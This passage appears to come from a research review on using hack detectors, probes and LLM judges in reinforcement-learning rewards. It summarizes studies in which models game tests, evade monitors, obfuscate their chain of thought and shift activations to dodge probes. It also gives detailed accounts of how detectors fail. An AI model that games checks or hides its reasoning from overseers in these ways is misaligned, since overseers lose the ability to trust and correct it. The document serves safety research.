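If hacking is the only concern, the formulas support the advice, because a looser threshold lowers the required penalty at every solve rate. Most of the gain comes from moving from the strict threshold to the standard one. At λ = 1 and *q* = 0.35, hacking leads honest work by 0.53 with the strict threshold, 0.24 with the standard one and 0.17 with the loose one. This is consistent with the experiments, in which the strict threshold failed.

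The second number in each pair is the argument against high recall. With the loose threshold, no penalty works unless the solve rate is above 0.45. The starting solve rate is 0.49 on the easiest of the three coding data sets that Wong and colleagues built, and they separately recommend training on easier problems. The formulas suggest that high recall should be combined with easier problems.

However, the loose probe did not always make the policy give up. In the run that began with 60% false alarms, giving up should have earned far more reward than honest work, but the policy kept solving problems and shifted its activations instead. The formulas assume that the probe never flags a wrong answer, but this probe flagged most answers of any kind.

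The false alarms that come with high recall are easier to tolerate when they don't reduce the policy's reward, as with screening. In the medical chat environment, screening worked with a lower threshold that raised detection from 18% to 75% but also caused many more false alarms.

Checking flags before they affect the reward can also protect honest work. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) simulated a system in which a probe flags possible lies and a careful reviewer examines only the flagged answers. A truthful answer earns a reward of 1 whether or not the probe flags it, an undetected lie earns 2, and a detected lie earns −1. False alarms therefore take up the reviewer's time but don't reduce the model's reward.

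A lie earns an average reward of 2 − 3*t*, so honesty should earn more once the detection rate *t* exceeds a third. The probe caught about 35% of lies even at its strictest threshold. Yet GRPO produced honest models only when the detection rate or the KL penalty was high enough, and otherwise some models lied in more than 85% of their answers. The calculation is approximate because the models trained on a learned reward model rather than on these values, but the results suggest keeping the detection rate well above a third. With direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of answers instead of generating new ones during training, the models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

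## When the model learns to satisfy the detector instead of behaving

Penalties, gates and vetoes all reward the policy for a low detector score. Honest work usually gets a low score, but so does a hack that the detector misses, and that hack also earns the task reward. In *detector gaming*, the score falls while the misbehavior continues. A few hacks that escape the detector are enough to cause this, even without any plan to deceive.

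### How a rare kind of hack takes over

The replicator equation shows why a detector can seem to work for a while before it fails. Take the binary gate and the detector from the running example, with a solve rate of 0.35. Suppose 10% of attempts are initially plain hacks, which the detector flags 90% of the time, and 0.1% are hidden hacks, which it flags 10% of the time, the same rate as for honest work. The average reward is then 0.10 for a plain hack, 0.315 for honest work and 0.90 for a hidden hack. If these averages stay fixed, the share of each kind is proportional to its starting share times exp(average reward × time). The table shows how the shares change, with time in arbitrary units.

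| Time | Honest | Plain hacks | Hidden hacks | Share of hacks flagged | Share of all attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 89% | 18% |
| 5 | 94.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 62% | 13% |
| 10 | 71.5% | 0.9% | 27.6% | 13% | 11% |
| 15 | 12.2% | 0.1% | 87.8% | 10% | 10% |

At first the gate works as the developer intended, and the hack rate falls by almost half. The hack rate then climbs to 88% by the end of the run, while the flag rate keeps falling to 10%, the same rate that false alarms alone would produce for a policy that never hacks. A developer who watches only the flag rate would see steady improvement.

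Honest work earns only 0.90 even at a solve rate of 1, so no improvement in solve rate can make it score higher than hidden hacking. The outcome depends on whether the policy ever produces a hidden hack, and on whether hidden hacks really pass as often as plain ones. They might pass less often if hiding a hack means leaving out reasoning that the policy needs to carry it out.

### Penalizing the reasoning

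Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a detector gains from reading this text. While OpenAI was training a frontier model, the model discovered two hacks that worked in nearly every coding environment. A text search could find both hacks afterward, so the team knew which attempts contained them. A GPT-4o judge caught 95% of these hacks when it read both the reasoning and the actions, and 60% when it read only the actions.

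Models often state openly in their reasoning that they plan to hack a task. One explanation is that a model that has just written that it will skip the tests is more likely to skip them, so the statement and the hack tend to occur together. This makes it tempting to penalize the reasoning.

To test such a penalty, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model in the same kind of environment. The agents could edit the tests, although the prompt told them not to. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. The judge read only the reasoning. In the baseline run, the reward depended only on the tests. In the other run, an attempt also had to avoid being flagged by the judge to earn the reward, which amounts to a binary gate.

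In the baseline run, cheating rose steadily, and by halfway through training the judge caught almost all of it. The gated agent produced more genuine solutions throughout training and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the judge's detection rate fell to nearly zero. The agent's reasoning now read like ordinary work on the problem, even in attempts where it ended up editing a test.

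They also used the judge as a filter, drawing up to 32 solutions per problem and keeping the first one without a flag. Early in training, the gated agent produced more genuine solutions than the baseline agent and no more hacks. From about a quarter of the way through, the share of problems on which a hack got past the filter rose quickly for the gated agent and stayed low for the baseline agent. By the middle of training, however, the baseline agent often failed to produce a single acceptable solution in 32 tries, which is a drawback, but one the developer can see.

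In principle, a developer could stop training before the model starts hiding its misbehavior. Baker and colleagues could locate that point only because they had built an environment where cheating was easy to verify, and a developer who could verify cheating that easily everywhere would have little need for the detector. They suggest that developers instead accept a *monitorability tax*, meaning a somewhat weaker or more expensive model, to avoid putting training pressure on its reasoning.

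The experiment made hacks easier to hide because the judge couldn't see the agent's actions and the hacks were simple enough to carry out without written reasoning. More complicated hacks may need it, though Baker and colleagues expect that to become less true as models improve.

A model that learns to evade the detector can also evade it on tasks absent from training. *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises* describes a replication on Qwen3-4B, followed by tests on such tasks, including a medical one where the hack is to flatter the user. The model kept hacking on these tasks, and the detector flagged almost none of its reasoning. The published graphs show the clearest examples from four runs, so they are evidence that transfer can happen but not a reliable measure of how often.

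### Penalties on the output alone

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) shows that training against a detector can change the model's reasoning even when the detector reads only the final output. This can happen in two ways. First, the same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so an update that makes outputs look safer can make the reasoning look safer too. Second, innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to innocent-looking output, so rewarding the output also reinforces the reasoning that came before it. This second effect is hard to avoid with GRPO, which normally gives every token in an attempt the same advantage.

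They measured the effect in three environments, averaging ten runs for each condition:

- **A terminal task.** Qwen3-8B could reliably submit the right answer only by reading it from the script that checks answers. After training with a penalty on mentioning this in the output, the model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its reasoning mentioned the script less often.
- **Questions with a hint.** The correct answers were random and appeared only in a hint, so Qwen3-4B had to use the hint to score well. Under the penalty it went on using the hint and mentioned it much less in its reasoning.
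- **Factoring a derivative.** The penalty was for writing out the full derivative in the output, and the derivative disappeared from the reasoning too.

The third result is weaker evidence than the others. A reader pointed out that if writing the derivative is the bad behavior, a model that stops writing it has stopped misbehaving. Drori and colleagues agreed that this environment shows a large change in the reasoning but no obfuscation.

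They tried two remedies, one for each mechanism. One has separate models write the reasoning and the output. The other removes the part of the update that reinforces reasoning for leading to a safe-looking output. Together, the remedies eliminated the effect in the terminal task while keeping the reward high, and they restored most of the missing reasoning in the derivative task. In the hint task, the combination kept the reasoning informative, but the training reward dropped to almost zero, so developers can't yet count on fixing the problem without losing reward.

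Rewarding reasoning or output need not damage the reasoning. The effect should depend on whether text that satisfies the detector can also describe the work that earns the task reward. If the detector penalizes any mention of cheating while the tests reward cheating, no honest description satisfies both, so the two rewards are *in conflict*. A rule that reasoning must come in numbered steps is *orthogonal* to the task reward, because a policy can describe a hack in numbered steps as easily as a solution. Rewarding valid steps in a proof is *aligned* with rewarding a correct result, because writing valid steps helps to produce one. Only rewards in conflict should push a policy to hide what it does.

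By this account, a hack detector conflicts with the task reward wherever a loophole is open, until the developer closes it. The account also predicts that the policy will hide less when it has to write down its reasoning to do the task. Drori and colleagues describe their results as consistent with that prediction, because the model didn't need the text that went missing.

### The order in which probes fail

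A policy can evade a probe by writing hacks that the probe scored low from the start, or by shifting its activations, which appears as representation drift. Wong and colleagues tracked both during training.

In all of their runs with a probe penalty, the policy first found hacks that the probe already missed, and its activations shifted only after hacking had become common. A developer who examined only the finished model from one of these runs would find shifted activations and might wrongly conclude that the shift had allowed the hacking to start.

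Better coverage helps but doesn't prevent the shift. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on real hacks from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the same random seeds, hacking never broke out and the average drift was 0.0. With seven new seeds, which mainly change the order of the problems, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the drift was −0.32, at least as large as the −0.24 of the general deception probe. A probe that is safe only when the order stays the same has little practical use, since few developers can afford to do every training run twice.

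The Qwen3 235B judge's accuracy fell by 43% over the first three runs that included it in the reward. Wong and colleagues then gave the same answers to three judges that had not been used in training.

| Judge | Role in training | Fall in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | supplied the penalty | 43% | not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | none | 34% | 19% to 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | none | 33% | 14% to 51% |
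| GLM 5.1 | none | 30% | 12% to 48% |

The judges left out of the reward lost 70% to 79% as much accuracy as the one in it. The intervals are wide because there were only three runs, but all exclude zero. The policy had apparently learned something that makes language-model judges in general less accurate. All four judges used the same prompt, so different prompts might have made their mistakes less alike.

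### Rewarding a low score or pushing it down directly

If the detector is a probe, its score can enter training through the reward or through the loss. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, write the difference as two parts of one gradient. In simplified form, if *s* is the score of an answer and π is the probability that the policy writes it,

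gradient of the average score = average of (*s* × gradient of log π) + average of (gradient of *s*)

The left part changes which answers the policy writes, and a penalty in the reward uses only this part. The right part changes the weights so that the same answer gets a lower score, even if the answer is a hack.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared the two routes on GPT-OSS-20B. Their main detector, based on Representational Effective Theory (RET), compresses the activations up to each token into a few numbers and uses one of them as the hacking score. They tested it against a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations at one token, and a difference-of-means score, which measures how far the activations lie in the direction from typical honest text to typical hacking text. They prepared all the detectors before reinforcement learning, using text written by another model, and did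 not update them during training.

In the reward version, each token gets its own reward. Besides a small reward for format, a token that scores above 0.5 gets −4, and other tokens get +4 if the answer passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. If at least 20 tokens score above 0.7, no token in the answer gets the +4. Unlike standard GRPO, this can discourage the passage that contains the hack more than honest text elsewhere in the answer.

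They trained each version for 720 steps with three seeds. They then ran the 553 answers from their earlier test, 278 of them hacks, through each trained model to see whether its detector still flagged the hacks.

| Where the detector entered | Hacking during training | Alarms on known hacks at step 720 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, RET | near zero in all three seeds | nearly all |
| Reward, linear probe | near zero in all three seeds | nearly all |
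| Loss, RET | low for about 300 steps, then returned in all three | none |
| Loss, RET with a linear output | near zero in two seeds, returned in one | none |
| Loss, linear probe | returned in all three seeds | none |
| Loss, difference of means | returned in all three seeds | none |

The simple linear probe did as well as RET in the reward, so the route seems to matter more here than how sophisticated the detector is. The detector still has to be reasonable. The difference-of-means detector flagged ordinary text, and the reward based on it collapsed to zero. Ustaomeroglu and Qu stopped that run at step 90.

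The RET detector in the third row still separated hacking tokens from honest ones, despite the "None" in the last column. Its *AUROC* was 0.99, meaning that a randomly chosen hacking token outscored a randomly chosen honest one 99% of the time. Training had lowered the scores until they no longer crossed the old threshold, so a new threshold might have made the detector work again. Ustaomeroglu and Qu didn't test that during training. The replay also covers only text that someone else supplied, and a detector that recognizes old hacks could still miss new ones.

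Fel and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on an arithmetic game where the model must reach a target number. The prompt gives only a range, but the target is always the bottom of that range, so a policy can learn to solve the game honestly. The target is also in a file that the model is not allowed to open. With ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. With a probe penalty, the model almost stopped opening the file within about ten updates, and honest solving reached 96% to 98%. This held with and without gradients through the probe.

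The original probe worked much better after one version than after the other. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest attempts left unflagged. This equals (1 + *J*)/2, where *J* is Youden's index, so it can be converted into *J* and a break-even penalty weight. The last column uses a solve rate of 0.35.

| Original probe | Balanced accuracy | *J* | λ needed |
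|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| After training, reward only | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| After training, with gradients | 0.57 | 0.14 | 4.6 |

A penalty of 1 would still work with the probe in the middle row but would be far too small for the probe in the bottom row. In both cases, a new linear probe trained on the finished model reached 0.97 to 0.98, so the information was still there and had only moved.

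The good behavior carried over to chess puzzles that the models had never trained on, where a forbidden file held the best move. The original model looked at the file in 30% of episodes, the model trained with ordinary GRPO in 99%, and the models trained with a probe penalty in at most 0.4%.

In a second experiment, on harmful requests, Fel and colleagues isolated the effect of the gradient by starting with a penalty computed on a frozen copy of the model, then adding a gradient through the policy's own activations. The original probe's AUROC dropped from 0.82 to 0.67 on Mistral-7B and from 0.84 to 0.74 on a version of Llama-3-8B. They ran each setting with only one seed.

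Scoring with a frozen copy protects the activations because the policy can't change the network that computes the score. However, the policy can still game the score through the text it writes. In longer runs, answers turned into moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which count as harmless but are unhelpful.

### Is a penalty in the reward safe?

Wong and colleagues found that adding a probe penalty to the reward is enough to shift a policy's activations. The detectors of Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept working under such a penalty, and those of Fel and colleagues lost only some accuracy. These results disagree partly because of how they were measured. Drift is a change in score, and if every score falls by 0.24, the ranking of answers stays the same, but a fixed threshold works less well. At the standard threshold of 0.48, a hack that used to score 0.60 would score 0.36 and go undetected.

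The detectors also differed in accuracy. Wong and colleagues' standard probe caught about half of all hacks, so training could still reinforce many successful ones. The other two teams had nearly perfect detectors, and hacking never became common. Detector accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the probe trained on real hacks also stopped hacking, yet the activations still drifted.

Differences in normalization may explain more. Wong and colleagues divide by the spread of rewards, so a group in which every answer fails trains the policy on the detector's output alone. Ustaomeroglu and Qu do not divide by the spread. Fel and colleagues shrink the penalty in groups whose task rewards barely differ. Their rule also turns the penalty off when every answer in a group hacks equally well, so the penalty has to work before hacking becomes universal. Nobody has tested this explanation by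 changing only the normalization, though that experiment would be easy to run.

Keeping gradients out of the probe is clearly the better choice on this evidence, but it only slows the damage. It doesn't help detectors that read text. GPT-4o's detection rate collapsed and the Qwen judge's accuracy fell 43% when the detector was used only in the reward.

### Remedies for detector gaming

*Screening* stopped drift in Wong and colleagues' probe runs, but it doesn't discourage hacking. When Fel and colleagues dropped every attempt that opened the forbidden file, the model stayed honest in only one of three runs, whereas a probe penalty worked in all three.

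*Stronger judges* have worked better. In the biography environment, Wong and colleagues' first judge had no effect on made-up facts. With a more capable judge, a lower threshold and easier prompts, hacking was 86 percentage points lower than without a detector. Going back to the weaker judge or the higher threshold undid much of the gain. The same combination of changes cut flattery in the medical environment by 23 points without hurting accuracy. Letting the judge reason before answering helped less reliably. It made Qwen3 235B more accurate by the end of training but GLM 5.1 less accurate.

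*Retraining the detector* works well after training, as the recovered probes show, but is riskier during training. In the experiment on harmful requests, updating the probe after every step didn't stop the original probe's AUROC from falling from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. A new linear probe could still reach 0.84 to 0.86.

An experiment on a toy network in the same paper suggests that frequent retraining can eventually make matters worse. Fel and colleagues repeatedly used a linear method to find an unwanted feature and deleted it from the activations, while the task still rewarded using it. When deletions were 20 or more steps apart, the network rebuilt the feature in a new direction, which a new linear probe could find. When they were 10 or fewer steps apart, linear probes found almost nothing, but the network still used the feature and a nonlinear probe could read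 it almost perfectly.

A simplified version shows how this is possible. Let the unwanted feature *u* be +1 or −1, and let *c* be a useful feature that is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the network stores the product *uc*, its average is zero for both values of *u*, so a linear probe on *c* and *uc* learns nothing about *u*. But a later layer can recover *u* by multiplying *uc* by *c*, because *c*² = 1. The toy result comes from one seed and deleting a feature, which is harsher than penalizing it. In the language-model experiment, nonlinear probes did only slightly better than new linear ones.

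*Varying the criteria* keeps the policy from optimizing against a fixed target. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with a checklist as the reward, and used a stronger judge to score the answers every 20 steps. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. To counter this, they ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. They drop the same criteria for every answer in a group so that the rewards remain comparable.

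Randomly dropping checklist criteria slowed the decline without stopping it. By step 600, an eight-billion-parameter model had lost 21.5 points from its peak on the science questions with the full checklist, 18.0 with about 30% of criteria dropped and 16.4 with about 50% dropped. On the medical questions, the late average rose by only one or two points. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which improved the results further.

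The checklists concern quality, and that study did not use a hack detector. A developer could apply the idea by switching at random between several detectors, but the results on unused judges suggest that similar detectors may fail together. Four judges that lose accuracy together behave much like four copies of one criterion. A judge, a probe and a fixed rule should share fewer blind spots.

*A held-back detector* is used only as a check, not in the reward. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge revealed a decline that would otherwise have gone unseen. It cost about 20 times as much per token as the training judge, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for every answer. A held-back judge can still be misled by tricks the model learned against similar judges, as the falls of 30% to 34% show, so holding back a different kind of evidence is better.

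For reasoning models, that evidence could be the chain of thought, as long as training never penalizes it. Even then, it is hard to keep the evidence completely separate from training. OpenAI used flags from its reasoning judge to decide which training environments to repair. Baker and colleagues point out that this leaves the loopholes the judge misses, which could slowly favor hidden hacks, although they had seen no sign of this.

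If the reasoning has already become uninformative, later training might repair it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes a separate training stage that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the model's output. This stage uses neither the task reward nor a detector's verdict, so it gives the model no direct incentive to satisfy a particular detector.

### What laboratories say about training on these signals

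OpenAI treats readable reasoning as something to protect. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it an important part of the company's safety strategy. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports a worry, at OpenAI and elsewhere, that this readability may be fragile to changes in training methods and data, and to further scaling. In its work on how well models can control their reasoning, OpenAI says that reasoning traces provide "valuable signals during both training and deployment". These signals help detectors spot unsafe behavior, and they can do so without being part of the reward.

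Goodfire takes a more favorable view of training on internal signals. Fel and colleagues argue for measuring the risk of gaming, whereas others have treated it as a reason to avoid such training altogether. Their reason is that each form of gaming they found left a trace that a suitable probe could detect. They say it is an open question whether their favorable results will hold for frontier models and longer training.

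A company that decides not to train on a model's reasoning may still do so by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of episodes. This was at least the second such incident at the company. Redwood Research argues that the incident greatly reduces confidence that the model's reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave.

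## Testing the combined reward before and during a run

A hack that the detector misses looks like a success in the training logs, so developers need to test a combined reward before training on it. During training, they also need some measurements that are not used in the reward.

### Editing sample answers

The test that takes the least compute involves no training. The developer takes answers from the current model, changes each one in a single way, and records how the reward changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. The table gives the average change on a 100-point scale for three of its rewards: the plain sum of criteria, the same criteria grouped with their wording unchanged, and ProRubric, which also rewrites the groups and adds failure clauses.

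| Edit to the answer | Sum | Grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Paraphrasing alone changes the reward by about a point, so changes of that size mean little. Under the summed reward, deleting the key advice lowers the reward by no more than that, while naming one item raises it by 7.3 points. An answer with both edits gives worse medical advice, but it gains about 6 points under the summed reward if the two effects add up, and nothing under ProRubric.

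The test shows which edits raise the reward, but it doesn't fully predict what training will do. In science, naming an item didn't raise the reward, yet appropriateness still fell by 11 points under the sum. Adding correct material that nobody had asked for raised the reward there by 10.8 points. In creative writing, the same kind of addition raised it by 18.9 points, but appropriateness rose. If a bad edit raises the reward by a lot, that is a good reason to change the reward before training. Small increases don't prove that the reward is safe, because the test covers only edits that somebody thought of.

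For a coding environment with a detector, a developer could start with a correct solution, an honest failure and a hack for the same problem. The developer could then add a reassuring comment to the hack, add legitimate tests to the solution, and replace the failure with a blank answer. The combined reward should rank the solution highest and never rank the hack or the blank answer above the honest failure. Comparing the rewards would also expose the sign error, in which a flag raises the reward for a failed attempt.

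In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) reduce a similar test to two numbers. Their models explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked an action. The program is fully known, so they can compute how accurately an explanation names the real reasons. They had several faulty graders score explanations of known quality. For each grader, they measured the *selection error*, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations (ties count half), and whether its scores were too high or too low on average. Then they trained Qwen3-4B with each grader for 150 steps.

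| Grader | Selection error | Its scores | True score after training (0.73 before) | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | accurate | 0.84 and 0.91 | better explanations |
| Language-model judge | 0.09 | slightly low | 0.87 | as good as the exact grader |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.14 | too low | 0.68 and 0.65 | weaker learning signal |
| Ignores needless reasons | 0.21 | too high | 0.67 and 0.64 | explanations padded with extra reasons |
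| Checks only the decision | 0.50 | too high | 0.71 | full reward almost at once, no signal in 137 of 150 steps |

Among graders with the same selection error, those that scored too high did more damage, because the policy learned whatever they overrated. In ten repeat runs with different software and settings, the grader that ignores needless reasons lowered the true score every time, but only by 0.02 to 0.10 compared with exact grading, rather than about 0.22. So the test predicts the kind of failure better than its size. None of these graders contained a hack detector, but a missed hack also makes the score too high.

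### Choosing a detector that holds up

Accuracy on a fixed test set can rule out a bad detector, but it doesn't show which good detector will work best in training. The GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B judges looked equally good before training but led to final solve rates of 19.4% and 12.7%, respectively.

Wong and colleagues looked for the reason by comparing hacks from runs with the Qwen judge and hacks from runs with no detector. An explanation followed the code in 29% of hacks with the judge, up from 5% without a detector, and the share that printed labeled test results was 21%, up from 5%. Comments admitting that the code was broken or unfinished, which made a hack easier to catch, appeared in 6% of hacks with the judge, down from 42%. The judge's prompt included an instruction not to trust comments and explanations. Each feature alone correlates only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so no single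 one explains the judge's decline.

A developer could turn this list into a stress test by adding explanations, printed results and confident comments to known hacks, removing any admissions of hacking, and measuring how far each candidate's detection rate falls. Nobody has shown that such a test predicts results in training. A short trial run with each candidate takes more compute but is a more direct test. For this, the developer needs a slower, trusted way to label the hacks that appear near the end of the run.

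### Estimating *q*, *t* and *f*

The break-even conditions need three rates, and all of them should come from the model that the developer is about to train.

1. For the solve rate *q*, sample several answers per problem and grade them with the loophole closed. Wong and colleagues used 16. Keep the results for each problem, because an average hides the hard problems where hacking is most profitable.
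2. For the false-alarm rate *f*, run the detector on the honest answers in that sample.
3. For the detection rate *t*, collect hacks. They can come from a short run without the detector, or another model can write them.

Apparent false alarms are worth reading because the detector may have been right. Ustaomeroglu and Qu counted 14 for their main detector, and a language-model judge found reasoning related to an exploit in ten of them. In one, the model had decided to cheat but stopped before writing any code, so a checker that looked only at final answers labeled it honest.

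Small samples make the rates uncertain. Suppose a judge flags 67% of 50 known hacks and 3.5% of honest answers. The 95% interval for *t* runs from about 54% to 80%. At a solve rate of 0.35, the break-even penalty is then between 0.85 and 1.29 times the task reward, so a weight of 1 may not be enough. The developer should use the higher figure, as long as it stays below the level at which the model does better by giving up.

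### Why the training record isn't enough

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer can't tell from the training record alone whether the grader is accepting hacks. Their proof compares two worlds in which the same grader gives the same rewards. Every answer it accepts is correct in one world, but some are hacks in the other. Training produces the same answers, rewards and gradients with the same probabilities in both worlds. Any alarm that uses only this record must therefore go off equally often in both, however much of the data the developer collects.

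If a detector supplies part of the reward, its flags are part of the record too, and the same argument applies to the hacks it misses. A developer needs information about correctness from somewhere else. Four measurements can provide it or help to interpret it:

- **Task success without the loophole.** In the LeetCode environment, Wong and colleagues changed the name of the test function during evaluation, so an answer that redefined run_tests() gained nothing. For loopholes nobody has found yet, hidden tests of a different kind are the nearest substitute.
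- **The flag rate.** It is free, but a fall can mean either fewer hacks or a weaker detector.
- **A second detector that never affects the reward.** It should work differently from the first, since judges tend to fail together.
- **A sample of unflagged attempts checked by people.** This is the only one of the four that directly measures what the detectors miss.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how much a held-back check can reveal. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with a checklist reward. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger judges graded its answers to 300 test questions. The researchers counted how often all three judges disagreed when the training judge marked a criterion as newly satisfied. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the panel rejected 39% of these new gains on medical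 questions at the first check and 65% later on. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

The training reward did not reveal this. It peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, while the medical model trained with the weak judge did best on a separate health benchmark at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The panel also missed problems, because it used the same checklist. When strong judges compared answers without the checklist, they preferred the untrained model even to the one trained with the strong judge. A second detector should therefore use different instructions as well as a different model.

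With a probe, developers can also run a saved set of known hacks through each checkpoint. If the probe stops flagging them, the policy's activations have changed. This test doesn't work for a judge that reads only text, because its output on an old hack doesn't depend on the policy. Developers need new hacks to find out whether such a judge is failing.

### How many attempts to check by hand

Let *m* be the share of unflagged attempts that are hacks. The chance that *n* randomly chosen unflagged attempts contain no hacks is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. If *m* were 1%, the chance of finding no hacks in 300 checks would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So if 300 checks find no hacks, the developer can be 95% confident that *m* is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on *m* after *n* checks with no hacks is 3/*n*.

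| Attempts checked | Hacks found | Upper limit on *m* (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

A low *m* doesn't mean the detector catches most hacks. Suppose it flags 1,000 of 10,000 attempts, and reviewers confirm that 90 of those are hacks. If the reviewers also check 300 of the other 9,000 attempts and find no hacks, there could still be up to 90 hacks among the 9,000, so the detection rate could be as low as 50%.

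The limit also assumes that reviewers recognize every hack they see. If they recognize only 80%, the limit rises from 1.0% to 1.2%. A model's labels need checking for the same reason. People agreed with the grading judge on 96% of 50 answers in Wong and colleagues' medical environment, and with 88.5% of the labels on individual facts in the biography environment.

Spreading 300 checks evenly over ten checkpoints leaves only 30 for each. If 2% of unflagged attempts at a checkpoint are hacks, 30 checks will find at least one only 45% of the time. Checking only unflagged attempts that earned the task reward is more efficient, since an attempt that failed can't be a successful hack.

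### Signs of trouble

The table combines the four measurements. "Task reward" means the reward before any penalty or gate.

| What is happening | Task reward | Success without the loophole | Flags | Unflagged attempts | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking despite the detector | rises | stalls or falls | rise, many of them correct | some hacks | raise the penalty if the workable range allows it; otherwise improve the detector or use easier problems |
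| Detector gaming | rises | stalls or falls | fall | many hacks | return to a checkpoint from before the flags fell and use a different kind of detector |
| Over-penalizing | stalls | stalls or falls | frequent, mostly false alarms | few hacks, more evasive wrong answers | lower the penalty, raise the threshold or switch to a gate |
| Collapse | near zero | near zero | near zero | blank or trivial answers | restart from an earlier checkpoint with a lighter penalty and no division by the spread |
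| Detector weakening without hacks | rises | rises | fall well below the initial false-alarm rate | no hacks | replay known hacks; retrain the probe or replace it |

Raising the penalty is the wrong response to gaming, because it increases the reward for evading the detector and has no effect on hacks the detector already misses. Over-penalizing needs a quick response because it can lead to collapse, which leaves training without the signal it needs to recover.

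The case in the last row is easy to miss because the answers look fine. If the policy is honest and the detector is unchanged, the flag rate should settle near the false-alarm rate. If it falls to almost zero, either the policy has learned to avoid harmless features that used to cause false alarms, or the detector has stopped working. If the detector is a probe, replaying known hacks can show which of these happened.

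### Several seeds and longer runs

One run without hacking is weak evidence that the setup prevents it. When Wong and colleagues screened with perfect labels, four of ten runs ended in hacking. If 40% is the true rate, an experiment with three seeds would show no hacking 22% of the time. The formula for hand checks also applies to runs, and gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 63% after three clean runs and 26% after ten.

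Few developers can afford ten full-size runs, but they can compare rules by repeating a smaller version of the run. They need to repeat it even when no run fails, because the seed can change which rule does better. On one science benchmark in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, ProRubric did 3.5 and 5.6 points worse than the plain sum with two seeds and 6.6 points better with the third.

Hacking can return when training continues, which is why Ustaomeroglu and Qu doubled their training from 360 to 720 steps. Other failures come early. In a repeat of the medical experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps of training on the plain sum, and eventually to 23.8. Checks should therefore be frequent at the start, and in at least one trial run, training and checks should continue past the planned end.

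### Easier problems

If these checks reveal hacking, changing the problems may help as much as changing the detector. Wong and colleagues compared three sets of 992 coding problems, on which the untrained model's solve rates were 20%, 38% and 49%. Without a detector, all runs on the hardest set ended in hacking, as did 60% of runs on the easiest. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set, and models trained on it scored about four points higher on the same test problems.

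With ten runs per set, a difference between ten and six could be luck (a two-sided exact test gives *p* = 0.09). The delay is stronger evidence (*p* < 0.001). The easier problems also seem to do more than delay hacking. When Wong and colleagues extended the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps, the hacking rates barely changed.

Average reward doesn't explain why any of these runs stayed honest, because even at a solve rate of 49%, a hack earns more on average than an honest attempt when there is no detector. Group normalization partly explains it. In a group of 16, a lone hack has an advantage of +1.73 when there are three honest solutions, but only +0.88 when there are eight. The smaller advantage slows the spread of hacking, which gives honest solving more time to improve.

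### Redesigned detectors for medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two other environments. They lowered the detector's threshold to catch more hacks, replaced hard prompts with easier ones, and either used a more capable judge or switched the probe from a penalty to screening. The table compares hacking after training in these runs with hacking in runs that had no detector.

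| Environment | Detector | Original design | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | probe | no reduction | 22.4 points lower |
| Medical chat | judge | some reduction | 23.2 points lower |
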